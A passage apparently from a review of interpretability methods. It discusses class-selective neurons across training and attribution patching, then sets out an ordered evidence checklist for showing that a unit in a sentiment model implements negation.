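Later work suggests why a network might have selective units that contribute little to its performance. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in an image classifier throughout training. It rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the final network, while penalising it from the fifth pass onward made little difference.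 The selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network may therefore be left over from an earlier stage of training.

In the last group of layers, however, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. The depth of a sentiment or negation unit may matter in the same way, although nobody has repeated this experiment on the networks in this field.

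A large change in activation also has little effect if the later layers hardly respond to it. In the discussion of the forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall*, its author compares pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as Dallas and San Francisco, and reports that many neurons changed a lot but had a tiny gradient and didn't carry the change to the answer. This evidence is informal, but it agrees with the idea behind attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient.

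### From a difference in activation to a mechanism

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too often stop once they have found a compelling visualization or a selective neuron. They show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages. "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to falsify. "We should find selective neurons" is testable, but finding some explains little. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest predicts that the drop in accuracy will occur on inputs with the relevant feature, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing a direction across many neurons will do more damage.

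These two ablations test only what the network needs, because both remove something. They therefore don't separate necessity from sufficiency, despite the claim that they do. To test sufficiency, researchers have to add the signal where it is absent.

For negation, the evidence should come in roughly this order:

1. The unit's activation changes when "not" replaces "also", with adjectives and negators that played no part in choosing the unit.
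2. The unit's pattern in the two-by-two design fits its proposed role in several kinds of text, and by the end of the phrase its activation differs between "never good" and "not only good".
3. The unit does better than other units and than random directions with similar variance. If a weighted combination does much better still, the claim should be about that direction.
4. Giving the unit its "also good" value while the model processes "not good" moves the output towards the one for "also good". The same change to control units whose activations differ just as much has a smaller effect. If nothing happens, researchers repeat the test with likely copies before they reject the unit.
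5. The replacement leaves sentences without negation, and predictions unrelated to sentiment, mostly unchanged.
6. Giving the unit its "not" value in "also good" and "also bad" makes the first more negative and the second more positive. If both become more negative, the unit only signals negative sentiment.
7. Researchers can trace what sets the unit after "not" and which later components read it, and blocking either connection removes the effect.
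8. The resulting account predicts behaviour that nobody used to build it, such as how far the effect of "not" reaches, how the model handles "not very good", and which negated phrases it gets wrong because the unit failed to respond.
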